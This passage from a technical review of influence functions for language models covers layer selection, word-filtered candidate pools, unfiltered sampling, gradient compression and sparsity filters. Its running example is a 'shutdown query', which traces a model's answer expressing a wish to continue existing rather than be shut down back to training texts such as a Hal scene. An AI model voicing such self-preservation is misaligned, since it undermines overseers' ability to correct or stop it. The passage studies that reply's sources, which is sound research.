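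Part of the disagreement about layers may be about how to combine their scores. Adding or averaging lets one layer with very large values decide the result. Vitel and Chhabra tried two alternatives, both of which rank the training examples separately for each layer and validation example. One adds up the ranks, and the other counts votes against the lowest-ranked training examples. Voting usually beat averaging for dot products and DataInf, though it made cosine similarity worse on Mistral. With voting, dot-product scores from Mistral's classification head rose from twelfth place among the configurations to joint first, so the head evidently held useful information that averaging had obscured. But both alternatives also ignore validation examples that the model gets wrong, and averaging does not, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to ranks or votes.

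Combining ranks discards the size of the differences between scores. Suppose X's middle-third score rises from 0.06 to 0.10. Its total is now 0.12, compared with Y's 0.09, but Y still ranks first in two of the three thirds, so a majority vote would place Y first. Ranks are useful for checking whether one layer group dominates the list, but a researcher who wants to say how much a sequence mattered needs the sum of scores, which, unlike a sum of ranks, estimates a change in log-probability.

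Finding mislabelled data differs from explaining a pretrained model's output in several ways that affect which layers look best:

- A filter has to get a large group roughly right. With 4,500 examples, 900 labels are wrong and the filter removes 1,350 examples, of which about 270 would be mislabelled if it chose at random. An influence study depends on a few sequences at the very top of a list of millions.
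- A mislabelled example conflicts with most of the validation set, so any layer that registers the conflict will do. The passages behind the shutdown reply are ordinary text, and they differ in how they relate to one particular completion.
- Retrained accuracy rewards a filter for removing bad examples. It gives no credit for distinguishing a passage that shares the query's theme from one that shares its wording.

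The weights differ too. Vitel and Chhabra fine-tuned with LoRA matrices attached to the query and value projections of the attention layers, so "middle attention layers" means those small added matrices. They neither trained nor scored any MLP weights, so we can't use their results to choose between attention and MLP weights. They suggest that a better choice of layers could improve on the poor results Li and colleagues got by averaging over all layers, but they did not rerun those tasks.

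*Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) used gradients from every third layer of LLaMA-2-7B to select fine-tuning data for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. It also got strong results from the middle of the network, around layer 15. Like the earlier study, it tested which data make a better model. Someone filtering or selecting fine-tuning data has reason to try the middle layers first, but neither study gives a reason to drop the other layers when explaining an output.

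### Comparing layer groups over one pool

A study can report much more about a model's layers than it usually does, with little extra computation or storage. The program computes EK-FAC scores layer by layer and then adds them up, so it can save a subtotal for each group of layers. For nine groups and 10 million sequences, the subtotals take up 360 megabytes per query at four bytes each. If the study saves them for the whole pool, it can rank every sequence by any of these groups, including sequences outside the all-layer top 10,000.

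Researchers should report each displayed passage's score from each layer group as well as its total. They should also state whether they added, averaged or ranked the groups' scores, and whether they rescaled the gradients for each layer or for the whole model. If one group supplies nearly all of a passage's score, its rank depends heavily on including that group.

A study can run this check by ranking the same pool by each group alone, then leaving out each group in turn, and listing the sequences that enter or leave the top 50 compared with the full ranking. Leaving out one group at a time is the closer test of the study's conclusions, because it shows how a slightly different choice would have changed the ranking. The single-group rankings are more extreme, but they help explain any changes. In the made-up example, they would show that X depends on the middle third and that Y gets nothing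 from it.

Attention takes more work, because the researcher has to fit curvature for those weights and compute their gradients. A smaller pool is enough for a first look, and the mix of random and top-ranked sequences used for the curvature check works here too. The random sequences matter because some may be influential mainly through attention. If the pool contained only the top-ranked sequences from the MLP list, adding attention could reorder them but could not bring in such a sequence.

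As with the curvature check, someone should read the sequences that enter and leave the list without being told which entered and which left. If dropping the upper layers replaces passages that repeat "continue existing" with stories about characters facing death, the apparent level of abstraction depends on the layers scored, and the study should report both lists.

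## Filtering candidate training sequences by shared words

Curvature and layer choices can only reorder sequences that receive a score, and most of a training corpus never receives one. Scoring a sequence requires running the model forwards and backwards over it to compute its gradient. EK-FAC doesn't reduce this computation, because it speeds up only the multiplication by the inverse curvature. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, needed about an hour on 16 GPUs to score 100,000 documents for one query on a model with a billion parameters. At that rate, 10,000 documents would take about 1.6 GPU-hours and 10 million would take about 1,600.

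A word search can filter candidate training sequences without running the model. Grosse and colleagues reasoned that relevant sequences should share some tokens with the query, so they computed gradients only for the 10,000 best matches for each query. *Farewell to Aimless Large-scale Pretraining* (2023) describes a similar shortcut for choosing pretraining data. The method combines a word search with influence scores from the last layer alone, so it could miss useful sequences that use different words or whose influence runs through other layers.

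### How the filter scores a sequence

The 2023 filter belongs to a family of methods called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which rank texts by the words they share with a query and give rare words more weight. Grosse and colleagues modified BM25, a widely used member of the family. For a query with tokens $q_1,\dots,q_T$ and a candidate $D$, the score is

$$\text{score}(Q,D)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{(k_1+1)\,e(q_t,D)}{k_1+e(q_t,D)}\;\mathrm{IDF}(q_t),\qquad \mathrm{IDF}(q)=\log\left(\frac{C-n(q)+0.5}{n(q)+0.5}+1\right)$$

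Here $e(q,D)$ is 1 if token $q$ occurs anywhere in $D$ and 0 otherwise. $C$ is the number of documents in the corpus, $n(q)$ is how many of them contain $q$, and $k_1$ is a constant set to 1.5.

The 2023 paper defines $T$ as the number of tokens in the candidate, which can't be what the formula needs. Every token of $D$ occurs in $D$, so the sum would not depend on the query at all. The version above sums over the query's tokens instead. This fits the paper's remark that a token counts for more the more often it appears in the query. (One could also sum over those tokens of the candidate that appear in the query, in which case a text would gain by repeating a rare word.)

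Since $e$ is always 0 or 1, the fraction is 0 for a missing token and $(k_1+1)/(k_1+1)=1$ for a shared one. The value of $k_1$ therefore has no effect. In ordinary BM25, $e$ would be a count, and $k_1$ would control how quickly further repetitions stop adding to the score. The second formula simplifies too, which leaves

$$\text{score}(Q,D)=\sum_{t:\;q_t\in D}\log\frac{C+1}{n(q_t)+0.5}$$

The filter just adds up the rarity of the shared tokens. In a corpus of one million documents, a token contributes the following:

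| Documents containing the token | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 |
| 20,000 | 3.91 |
| 100,000 | 2.30 |
| 500,000 | 0.69 |

Take a query with one rare name, found in 100 documents, and ten common words, each found in half of them. A document that shares only the name scores 9.2. One that shares all ten common words but not the name scores 6.9, so it ranks lower even if it is about the same subject. It would take 14 words that common to outrank the name. A translation into another script, with no tokens in common, scores zero. (A Turkish translation might still share the name, while a Korean one probably wouldn't.)

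Each word counts as one token in these numbers. Language models often split an unusual name into several pieces, and each piece may be fairly common in other words. The filter can then give a document a higher score for containing the pieces, even if the name itself never appears.

The cut-off can distort the results as much as the weighting. Suppose the query's rarest word occurs in 20,000 of the million documents, and no document without it can make up the missing 3.9 points from other shared words. Then all 10,000 selected documents will contain the word, and so will every sequence the researcher finds influential, regardless of what the model learned from the 980,000 documents without it.

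### Effects on a study's conclusions

For the shutdown query, the filter gives a passage a higher score for containing "consent" or "existing" in any context. A story about a robot that begs its owner not to switch it off scores only for the words it shares with the query, not for the similar idea. The filter is therefore less likely to keep paraphrases, translations and stories with a parallel theme, which are the sequences that would suggest a model had learned something more general than a string of words. Because the filter removes much of this evidence, a filtered study can make a model look as if it mainly repeats phrases.

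Filtering also makes it harder to compare queries. If a researcher asks a model whether it consents to being shut down and then whether it agrees to be switched off, the two queries have different candidate pools. If the top sequences differ, the model may have drawn on different texts for the two answers, or the filter may have supplied different candidates. Grosse and colleagues raise this problem and conclude that filtering "significantly biases the results", and they used unfiltered data for most of their analyses.

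Rankings for different queries can differ because each query's filter admitted a different pool of sequences. Merging the pools and scoring every sequence for every query removes this source of difference. With 20 queries, the merged pool has at most 200,000 sequences, and the program needs to compute each sequence's gradient only once. Sequences that no query's filter admitted are still missing.

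Comparing two models on the same query is safer, because the filter doesn't use the model and both models therefore get the same 10,000 candidates. But if the larger model is influenced more by sequences that share the query's theme but few of its words, the filter will remove more of the larger model's influential sequences, and the two models will look more alike than they are.

The bias toward shared words doesn't always decide the result. Among the filtered sequences, the top one for the shutdown query on the 52-billion-parameter model was still the monologue in which a chronically ill person's organs quarrel. It is linked to the query by its theme of carrying on through misery and exhaustion, rather than by a shared phrase. The monologue contains "shut", "down" and "living", but in expressions like "everyone shut up", and these accidental matches may have helped it pass the filter.

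The query's length probably helped too. The shutdown dialogue is about a hundred words long, so a 512-token passage has many chances to share some of them. A ten-word query has far fewer words to match, so its pool should be narrower.

We also can't tell from the monologue's top ranking whether the filter excluded the Hal scene. If the Hal scene was in the filtered pool, the monologue must have scored higher, and the unfiltered scan must have missed the monologue because it covered only part of the corpus. Otherwise, either the filter removed the Hal scene or the data it searched didn't include it.

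### How many influential documents a word filter misses

Anders and colleagues provide the most direct measurement. They drew 100,000 training documents and ranked all of them twice for each of 100 queries, once by BM25 and once by EK-FAC influence. Each query consisted of a prompt and the model's own response. Because both methods ranked the same documents, we can see what a BM25 filter would have kept. For OLMo2-1B, a model with a billion parameters, the averages were:

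| Documents kept by BM25 | Share of all documents | Share of the 100 most influential documents kept |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 28% |
| 20,000 | 20% | about 65% |

Shared words are clearly informative, since a random choice of 1,000 documents would keep 1% of the most influential ones and BM25 keeps 28%. But that filter still loses 72 of the top 100, and even keeping a fifth of the corpus would lose about 35. These figures are averages, and the two rankings agreed almost completely for some queries and not at all for others. A researcher who has scored only the filtered pool can't tell which kind of query they have.

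Anders and colleagues draw a conclusion more favourable to filtering. They recommend choosing candidates by BM25 and refining the list by influence, because influence separated BM25's top 100 documents from random ones fairly well, with an area under the curve of 0.83. However, that result shows only that documents chosen by BM25 tend to have high influence scores. A filter needs to find the documents with the highest influence scores, and BM25 identified those with an area under the curve of 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

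The 0.63 is probably too low for a single query. Anders and colleagues pooled the scores from all 100 queries, and BM25 scores are generally higher for longer queries. If the influential documents are spread evenly between the cut-offs in the table, the area within one query would be about 0.75. An area of 0.75 is still a poor basis for claiming that a filtered pool contains the most influential text.

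Some of the word overlap in influence rankings seems to reflect how the model responds to training, not just crude influence estimates. With EK-FAC, 11% of the top 100 documents matched BM25's, compared with only 1% for the cruder gradient dot product. However, closer agreement with BM25 does not by itself prove that influence scores are better.

Other features of the experiment limit how well it applies to the 2023 study. Anders and colleagues ranked documents by the absolute value of their influence, so their top 100 can include texts that made the response less likely. Their largest model had 1.7 billion parameters. Grosse and colleagues found less word overlap between queries and influential sequences in larger models, which suggests that a filter would miss more for larger models. A fixed pool of 10,000 is also a much smaller share of a pretraining corpus than the shares in the table,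 for example 0.01% of a corpus of 100 million sequences.

Shared words are a particularly poor guide to which training sentences teach a model grammar. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, researchers trained small language models on Wikipedia and looked for the sentences that had taught them 15 grammatical phenomena. They excluded sentences that directly contained a phenomenon and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest. In one test sentence, about patients who "didn't investigate themselves", the model has to prefer "themselves" to "itself". One of the influential sentences describes television personalities who "portray themselves". It has only part of the test sentence's structure, because the verb before "themselves" has a subject but that subject contains no relative clause like "who can sell some couch". The only notable word the two sentences share is "themselves".

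On average, the influential sentences had BM25 scores 1.15 to 1.33 times those of random sentences matched for length and word frequency. The 60,000 sentences with the highest BM25 scores averaged about twice the score of the influential ones. As a rough estimate, 12% to 20% of the influential sentences would have passed a BM25 filter of the same size, assuming that those that passed scored like typical BM25 choices and the rest scored like random sentences. Excluding the direct examples lowers the word overlap somewhat, but for most phenomena these examples made up less than a fifth of the 60,000 most influential sentences.

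### Queries that suit a word filter

A text is unlikely to teach a model the name of a country's first president unless it contains that name. Grosse and colleagues tested this with the invented fact that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. They wrote artificial training sequences and calculated how much each would influence the completion "Zorald Pfaff". Reworded sequences kept their influence as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came after the description. When the name was removed, the influence fell almost to zero. They found the same pattern for an invented substance and its ingredients.

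A filter that favours rare tokens should find most of the relevant text for such queries. It would also admit sequences that give the name before the description, which had much less influence. Including them only wastes some computation, because the influence calculation can rank them lower.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) traced 5,415 factual queries on a model with 8 billion parameters. It scored all 365 million passages of the training corpus without a word filter, so its results show which passages such a filter would need to keep. For facts whose two names appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, nearly 40% of the ten most influential passages per query stated the fact, and another 40% contained at least part of one of the names.

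Some partial matches would pass a filter easily, while others would be less likely to pass. A query about where Alemayehu Shumye died led to a profile of a political scientist whose first name is also Alemayehu, and the filter would give such a rare name a lot of weight. For a query about the country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, the top passage was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. It shares the word "Orchestra" with the query, but so do thousands of other passages, many of which will also mention Munich. Similarly, a passage that matches only because it mentions the United States is unlikely to be among the 10,000 kept.

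For named facts, a filter probably finds many of the influential sequences but not all. Chang and colleagues' method may overstate how often the names match, because it reduces the weight of gradient components that many factual queries share. That weighting favours text specific to each fact over text that teaches the general form of the answer.

The other good use of a filter is finding verbatim copying. A passage that contains the whole query gets the highest score the formula allows, so it will almost certainly enter the pool. Grosse and colleagues therefore regard filtered data as arguably the best place to look for memorised text. Apart from famous quotations and passages chosen to test memorisation, they found no clear case of an assistant copying a whole sentence or a paragraph's flow of ideas.

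Their argument is strongest for copies that are long or contain unusual words. The filter ignores word order and doesn't check whether the shared words are adjacent. If the model had copied one short sentence of everyday words from a text otherwise unrelated to the query, that text would score no better than thousands of others with the same words scattered through them. One can check for this by searching the corpus for each sentence of the completion as an exact string.

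### Filtering by meaning

A researcher can also choose candidates by similarity in meaning rather than by shared words. A separate model turns each text into a vector, called an embedding, and the search returns the texts whose vectors lie closest to the query's. *FastIF* (2020) describes an early version, based on the hypothesis that restricting the search to such neighbours would lose little in quality. Bao and colleagues chose sentence embeddings over TF-IDF because they expected texts with similar meanings to be more relevant and easier to interpret than texts with the same words.

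An embedding search can find a paraphrase that shares no unusual words with the query, and a translation if the embedding model covers both languages. But it may miss a text on another subject from which the language model learned a style, a method of reasoning or a grammatical pattern. For the shutdown query, it might well find the Hal scene, which is also about a machine at the end of its work. The story of a man dying of thirst in the desert has a different setting and characters, so an embedding search could miss it, as a word search could.

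Filtering with embeddings can also make the results look more relevant than the influence scores alone would justify. Bao and colleagues asked a model where fortune cookies originated, and it answered China. According to the most influential Wikipedia article, fortune cookies were not a Chinese tradition, and a similar cookie existed in nineteenth-century Japan. The filter had already chosen candidates close in meaning to the query, so the article's high relevance is weak evidence that the influence scores work well.

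### Estimating what the filter missed

A researcher can measure the loss from either kind of filter by scoring some of the sequences that it rejected.

1. Score the filtered pool and note its tenth-best influence score. This makes a steadier threshold than the best score, which depends on a single sequence.
2. Draw a random sample from outside the pool, without regard to the query, and score it with the same model, curvature approximation and layers.
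3. Count the sampled sequences that beat the threshold, applying any sparsity rule to both groups.
4. Divide this count by the fraction of the rejected sequences that the sample covers. The result estimates how many sequences outside the pool would have beaten the filtered pool's tenth-best.
5. Report the estimate with its uncertainty and read the sequences behind it, since they show what kind of text the filter excludes.

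Suppose the filter rejected 100 million sequences and the researcher scores one million of them, or 1%. If four exceed the threshold, the estimate is 4/0.01 = 400 missed sequences, and the filter would have found ten of about 410, or 2%. Because four is a small count, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 110 to 1,020, but even 110 missed sequences would mean that the published top ten was far from complete. Grosse and colleagues estimated that about 5 million unfiltered sequences would contain ten as influential as the filtered top ten, which implies a similar number, about 200, in 100 million sequences.

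Showing that a filter missed little is much harder. If none of the million sampled sequences scores above the threshold, the number missed could be as high as 300 at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to ten, the researcher would have to score 30 million sequences and find none above the threshold, and by then the filter would have saved very little computation. A sample of 100,000 is enough to expose a very poor filter, but each sequence found would represent 1,000 others. The researcher can use the same sample for every query in the study.

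Before scoring more sequences, the researcher can check where the ten most influential ones ranked in the word search. If they were all in the first few hundred results, a larger pool may add little. If they were spread evenly up to the 10,000th place, the cut-off probably fell in the middle of the relevant text. Sampling the sequences just below the cut-off separately from the rest also helps, with each group scaled by its own sampling fraction. If most of the influential sequences that the filter missed were just below the cut-off, a larger pool will recover them. If they were scattered through the corpus, shared words are the wrong basis for choosing candidates for that query.

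A study that scored only a filtered pool can report that a sequence has high influence, because the score doesn't depend on what else is in the pool. It can also report that a thematic parallel, such as the quarrelling organs, was influential, since the filter favours sequences that share the query's words. But it can't call its top result the most influential sequence in the training data. Nor can it conclude that nothing more abstract was influential, even if all of its top 100 sequences repeat the query's words, because the filter selected sequences for that overlap.

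## Scanning an unfiltered sample of the training data

For most of their analyses, Grosse and colleagues dropped the word filter and scored at least 10 million training sequences drawn without regard to any query. This removes the bias towards sequences that share words with the query, but it requires at least 1,000 times as many gradients as a filtered pool of 10,000. The sample also leaves out most of the corpus, so a scan can miss influential sequences by chance.

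### One pass for many queries

The gradient of a training sequence does not depend on the query, so a program can compute it once, take its dot product with many query gradients, and discard it. Suppose developers trained a model on a trillion tokens. Ten million sequences of 512 tokens make up about 0.5% of that corpus, so computing their gradients takes about 0.5% of the computation used for pretraining. Separate scans for 100 queries would take about half of the pretraining computation.

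To share a pass in this way, the program has to hold all the preconditioned query gradients (gradients multiplied by the inverse curvature) in memory. Each has as many entries as the model has scored weights, so only a handful fit. Grosse and colleagues compressed them so that more would fit.

The compression works because a layer's gradient is a sum of one outer product per token, $\sum_t g_t a_t^\top$, as *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains. Its rank, the number of independent outer products needed to write it, can't exceed the number of tokens. A query of 100 tokens therefore has a gradient of rank 100 at most, even in a layer with thousands of inputs and outputs. Plain K-FAC without damping would preserve this limit because it only multiplies the gradient by a matrix on each side, but EK-FAC divides each entry by a separate number, which can raise the rank.

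Grosse and colleagues found that the preconditioned gradients still compressed well, and kept a rank-32 approximation of each:

$$V \approx \sum_{k=1}^{32} u_k w_k^\top$$

For a training sequence with inputs $a_t$ and output gradients $g_t$, the layer's share of the dot product is then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{32}\sum_{t} (u_k\cdot g_t)\,(w_k\cdot a_t)$$

In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the vectors $u_k$ and $w_k$ have 655,360 entries in total, about 100 times fewer than the full matrix, so hundreds of queries fit in memory.

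On the 52-billion-parameter model, compressed and full scores for the shutdown query were highly correlated, and the reported error at rank 32 was negligible. This is good evidence that compression matters much less than the choice of curvature or layers. However, the top few sequences can change even when the correlation over many sequences is high. A researcher can check for this by rescoring the top 500 with the uncompressed query gradient, which requires only 500 more training gradients.

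### Storing the training gradients instead

To batch queries, the researcher has to choose them before the scan. If the shutdown results suggest a follow-up question, such as whether "switch you off" gives the same list as "shut you down", answering it requires another scan.

Storing the training gradients would avoid recomputing them, but in 2023 Grosse and colleagues ruled out storing them in full because loading them from disk was slower than computing them again. They also doubted that low-dimensional projections of the gradients would work well, since preconditioning makes most directions in parameter space about equally important.

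Newer results are more encouraging. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) project each training gradient to a smaller matrix and store a low-rank approximation of it. On GPT-2, even a rank-1 approximation kept a useful amount of attribution quality, and extra storage helped more when used for a larger projection than for a higher rank. They also used the method on a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

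Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) compress gradients further in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*. They keep the EK-FAC directions with the largest eigenvalues, find the combinations of these along which the training gradients vary most, and store only the sign of each resulting coordinate plus one scale per layer. For a 32-billion-parameter model, this can reduce a gradient from 62.4 gigabytes to about 116 kilobytes. Ten million gradients would then take about 1.2 terabytes, and one GPU would need about 690 hours to compute and store them at the reported 0.247 seconds each.

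Retraining such large models was impractical, so Heo and colleagues measured how well the compressed scores agreed with uncompressed EK-FAC, both over the whole ranking and near the top 20. Agreement generally improved with more storage, and for the 32-billion-parameter model it was still improving at the largest amount they tried, so the compression still loses some information. Part of the loss may come from discarding low-curvature directions, which Wang and colleagues found useful for predicting the results of retraining in two image classifiers. It makes sense to use such a store to find a few thousand candidates for each new query and then rescore them with full EK-FAC.

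According to Liu and colleagues, their own library and LogIX can reuse training gradients across queries, while Kronfluence cannot. Bergson can also store gradients. Stored gradients make new queries faster, but they cover only the sequences that the researcher sampled.

### What the sample misses

The hypothetical trillion-token corpus contains about 1.95 billion sequences, and each has a 0.512% chance of entering a scan of 10 million. If the scores are exact, the scan should give roughly these results:

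| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of including the single most influential sequence | 0.5% |
| Chance of including none of the true top 100 | 60% |
| Expected number of the true top 500 in the scan | 2.6 |
| Median true rank of the scan's top sequence | 135 |
| Average true rank of the scan's tenth sequence | about 1,950 |

The top sequence in such a scan is therefore probably outside the corpus's true top 100. It is still extreme, since a sequence ranked 135th out of 1.95 billion is far more influential than any a reader would find by browsing.

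The scan is much more likely to include repeated text. A passage that occurs once has a 0.5% chance of entering the scan, but one that occurs 200 times has a 64% chance of appearing at least once. A passage needs about 584 copies for that chance to reach 95%.

Grosse and colleagues ran a check on memorised text, searching unfiltered data with six queries containing famous passages that the assistant could complete. The top sequences always contained the exact passages. For famous quotations, all of the top 100 contained near-identical passages. If the scan covered 0.5% of the corpus, 100 copies in the sample would imply about 20,000 in the corpus. The check shows that influence scores rank verbatim matches highly when the scan includes them, but not that a scan would find a source the model saw once or twice.

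A low score also doesn't rule out copying. For the opening of *Anna Karenina*, the top sequence contained the exact sentence but scored only 0.009, because one more copy of a sentence the model already knows can hardly make that sentence more likely.

### How heavy the tail is

How much a larger scan would change the top score depends on how quickly high scores become rare. Grosse and colleagues fitted several distributions to the top 500 scores from over 5 million unfiltered sequences, and a power law fitted best for most queries. They also tested the power law's goodness of fit, using a p-value of 0.1 or less as the criterion for rejecting it. The shutdown query had a p-value of 0.92. Two of the eight queries were clearly below 0.1, and a third had a reported value of 0.10.

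The paper uses two conventions for the exponent $\alpha$. Its formula for the cumulative distribution is $1-(x/x_{\min})^{-\alpha}$, where $x_{\min}$ is the lowest score included in the fit, so the share of scores above $x$ falls as $x^{-\alpha}$. But the paper also gives the $n$th moment as infinite when $\alpha$ is below $n+1$, which holds if the density of scores falls as $x^{-\alpha}$ instead. The share above $x$ then falls more slowly, as $x^{-(\alpha-1)}$.

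The paper probably uses the density convention. This matches its statement that the fitted law for the shutdown query, with $\alpha=2.28$, has an infinite standard deviation. It also explains why the paper states the formula with the condition $\alpha>1$, which is necessary for a density but not for the formula as printed.

With that convention, the share of scores above $x$ falls as $x^{-1.28}$. In a scan ten times as large, the typical top score is the one that a tenth as large a share of sequences exceed, so it should grow by a factor of

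$$10^{1/1.28} \approx 6.0$$

The printed formula, taken literally, would give $10^{1/2.28}\approx 2.7$. Either way, the top score depends heavily on how much data the researcher scanned, so comparing top scores from scans of different sizes is misleading.

The top score also depends on chance. Under the same law, if two separate samples of equal size were drawn, there would be a 58% chance that one top score was more than twice the other. The score at a fixed rank, such as the 500th highest in 5 million, is a much steadier basis for comparison.

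Grosse and colleagues used the fitted laws to estimate that, for most queries, about 5 million unfiltered sequences would match the lexical prefilter's top ten. If $x$ is the filtered pool's tenth-best score, and the top 500 are one in 10,000 of the scanned sequences, the required number is

$$n = \frac{10}{10^{-4}\,(x/x_{\min})^{-(\alpha-1)}} = 10^5\left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{\alpha-1}$$

The estimate is sensitive to the filtered scores. With $\alpha=2.28$, doubling $x$ would raise the requirement from 5 million to about 12 million. An unfiltered scan that matched the filter's scores could also find different sequences.

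Scanning also doesn't necessarily take less computation than filtering. Five million gradients would be enough to score a separate filtered pool of 10,000 candidates for each of 500 queries. With fewer queries, filtering requires fewer gradients, so the reason to scan is to avoid lexical bias.

### How concentrated the influence is

On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of scanned sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. This is much more concentrated than an even spread, but 1% of 5 million sequences is still 50,000, so reading ten of them shows very little of what made the completion likely.

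Grosse and colleagues call this measure very crude because it leaves out negative scores. If many sequences raise or lower the completion's probability almost at random, their effects largely cancel, but the measure counts all the increases. This inflates the total, so the true concentration may be higher.

In plots of the tails for eight queries, influence scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. The completions contain far more information than any one of these scores could account for, so the researchers concluded that the model had learned them from many sequences together. The smooth decline in scores supports this conclusion, but the scan can't rule out a rare sequence with a much higher score. If the top score in a scan were 0.1, the power law for the shutdown query would predict a top score of about 0.6 in a scan ten times as large. Applying the law to a corpus 200 times the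 size of the scan would multiply the top score by about 60, but a fit to 500 points is too weak a basis for such a prediction.

### Claims that a sample can support

A random sample works well for estimating what kinds of text are influential. The top 500 of 5 million sampled sequences represent the top 0.01% of the corpus, with some error at the cut-off. If 150 of them were science fiction, the estimated share would be 30%, with a standard error of about two percentage points. Reading only the top ten gives a much less precise estimate. If six of the ten were science fiction, the 95% confidence interval would run from 26% to 88%. Researchers who want to describe the influential text as "mostly science fiction" should therefore classify a few hundred of the top sequences, or a random selection from them.

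Researchers can also use the same sample to compare models trained on the same corpus. Scoring identical sequences for both models prevents one model's list from being more thematic merely because its sample contained better stories. Researchers should again compare a few hundred sequences, because one unusual passage can change a top-ten list.

A sample can't identify the most influential document in the corpus. The Hal scene was the top sequence the scan found for the shutdown query, but Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the corpus may contain many more influential ones. A sample also can't show that a particular source is absent. A scan could find no story about a robot refusing to be switched off even if the corpus contained hundreds. Someone who suspects a specific source should search the whole corpus for it and score the matches, keeping those results separate from the random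 sample.

### The filter for sparse influence

Before choosing which sequences to display, Grosse and colleagues set aside those whose influence sat on very few tokens. To identify them, they split each sequence's score into one contribution per token, $b_t$, and calculated

$$\frac{\lVert b\rVert_2}{\lVert b\rVert_1} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_t b_t^2}}{\sum_t |b_t|}$$

They marked a sequence as spurious if this ratio was above 2/3. If $k$ tokens share the influence equally and the others have none, the ratio is $1/\sqrt{k}$:

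| Tokens sharing the influence equally | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | removed |
| 2 | 0.71 | removed |
| 3 | 0.58 | kept |
| 512 | 0.04 | kept |

The filter therefore removes a sequence only if a single token carries at least about two thirds of the total absolute influence, assuming the rest is spread thinly. It lets through some text that looks like noise. For a query asking for a plan to make paperclips, the sequence displayed for the 810-million-parameter model was the word "paper" repeated over and over, with a score of 0.910. It presumably passed because so many tokens shared the influence.

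Evidence is mixed on whether such sparse sequences are errors or real influences. Liu and Yang (2024), in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, argued that influence functions overrate tokens with large gradients. They fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies and tried to trace each personal detail the model recalled correctly back to its biography. On a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model, the gradient dot product ranked the right biography first in 5.6% of cases and EK-FAC in 9.3%. Rescaling every token's gradient to the same length raised the dot product's accuracy to 94.1%.

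They also retrained a model after removing individual tokens, and found that some tokens with large gradients had little or no effect on the final parameters. The test covered only 100 tokens and measured changes in parameters rather than in the model's answers. Still, it suggests a plausible reason why irrelevant sequences appear near the top of a list, since one token whose influence is overestimated could outweigh hundreds of others in the same sequence.

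However, a real source's influence may also come from only a few tokens, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found for invented facts. When a passage teaches a model a name, most of its influence may come from the tokens where the model has to predict that name. The sparsity filter is therefore riskier for factual queries than for the shutdown query, where many phrases in a relevant story could contribute.

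The way of splitting the score matters too. The 2023 filter uses the weight update at each token position, but that update also reflects information from the tokens before and after it. In a passage stating that water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen, this method put a lot of influence on the word "of". Grosse and colleagues also tried crediting each token with the effect of learning to predict it:

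$$b_t \approx \frac{1}{\delta}\Big[\log p(z_t\mid z_{<t};\,\theta^s+\delta v)-\log p(z_t\mid z_{<t};\,\theta^s)\Big]$$

Here $v$ is the preconditioned query gradient and $\delta$ is a small number. The program moves the parameters slightly in the direction that favours the query's completion and records how much more likely each training token becomes. With this method, "hydrogen" had the highest influence. The token scores from both methods add up to the same total, up to a constant factor, but a sequence's scores can look sparse under one method and not the other.

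A study can deal with this uncertainty by reporting its results with and without the filter:

1. List the top 50 sequences before filtering, with each one's score and sparsity ratio, and mark those that the filter would remove. Grosse and colleagues did something similar for several queries, publishing summaries by crowdworkers that included the sparse sequences.
2. State how many sequences the filter removes for each query and model. If it removes 20 of the top 50 for a small model but only five for a large one, the filter itself may account for part of the difference between their lists.
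3. For each removed sequence, find the tokens that carry the influence, check whether their gradients are unusually large, and recalculate the ratio with the prediction-based method.
4. Repeat the main analysis on both lists, including any classification by theme and any power-law fit, since a few overrated tokens could also make the tail look heavier.

If the shutdown list is mostly stories about survival both with and without the filter, the filter makes little difference to the conclusion. If the theme appears only after filtering, researchers should say so next to the passages they display.

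## Testing rankings against known sources and retraining

Comparing rankings shows how much the choice of curvature, layers or candidate pool affects them, but not which ranking is right. One way to find out is a recovery test, which checks whether a ranking finds known sources. Researchers plant these sources in the training data or separate them out from it, and train a second model without them to confirm that the first model learned the behavior or fact in question from them.

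The second model is necessary because a model can give the right answer without having been trained on any text that states it. For instance, it might name Warsaw as the capital of Poland only because Warsaw is the Polish city that appears most often in its training data. In that case, a ranking that failed to find a sentence stating the fact would not be wrong.

### Grammar and facts learned in pretraining

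Sindlinger and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2-type models trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. They covered four grammatical phenomena and a set of facts, and scored samples of 5 million sentences. Their test items come in pairs, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They ranked each training sentence $z$ by its influence on the correct member $s^+$ minus its influence on the incorrect one $s^-$:

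$$\Delta\mathcal{I}(z)=\mathcal{I}(z,s^+)-\mathcal{I}(z,s^-)$$

For the largest models, the results were:

| What the separated sentences teach | Accuracy with them | Accuracy without them | Best share of them in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" ("There are few cars") | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Negative polarity items ("I'm not playing anymore") | 86.0% | 54.0% | at most 51% |
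| Wh-island effects ("Which girls ran?") | 58.7% | 44.5% | at most 51% |
| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, from a mixed corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

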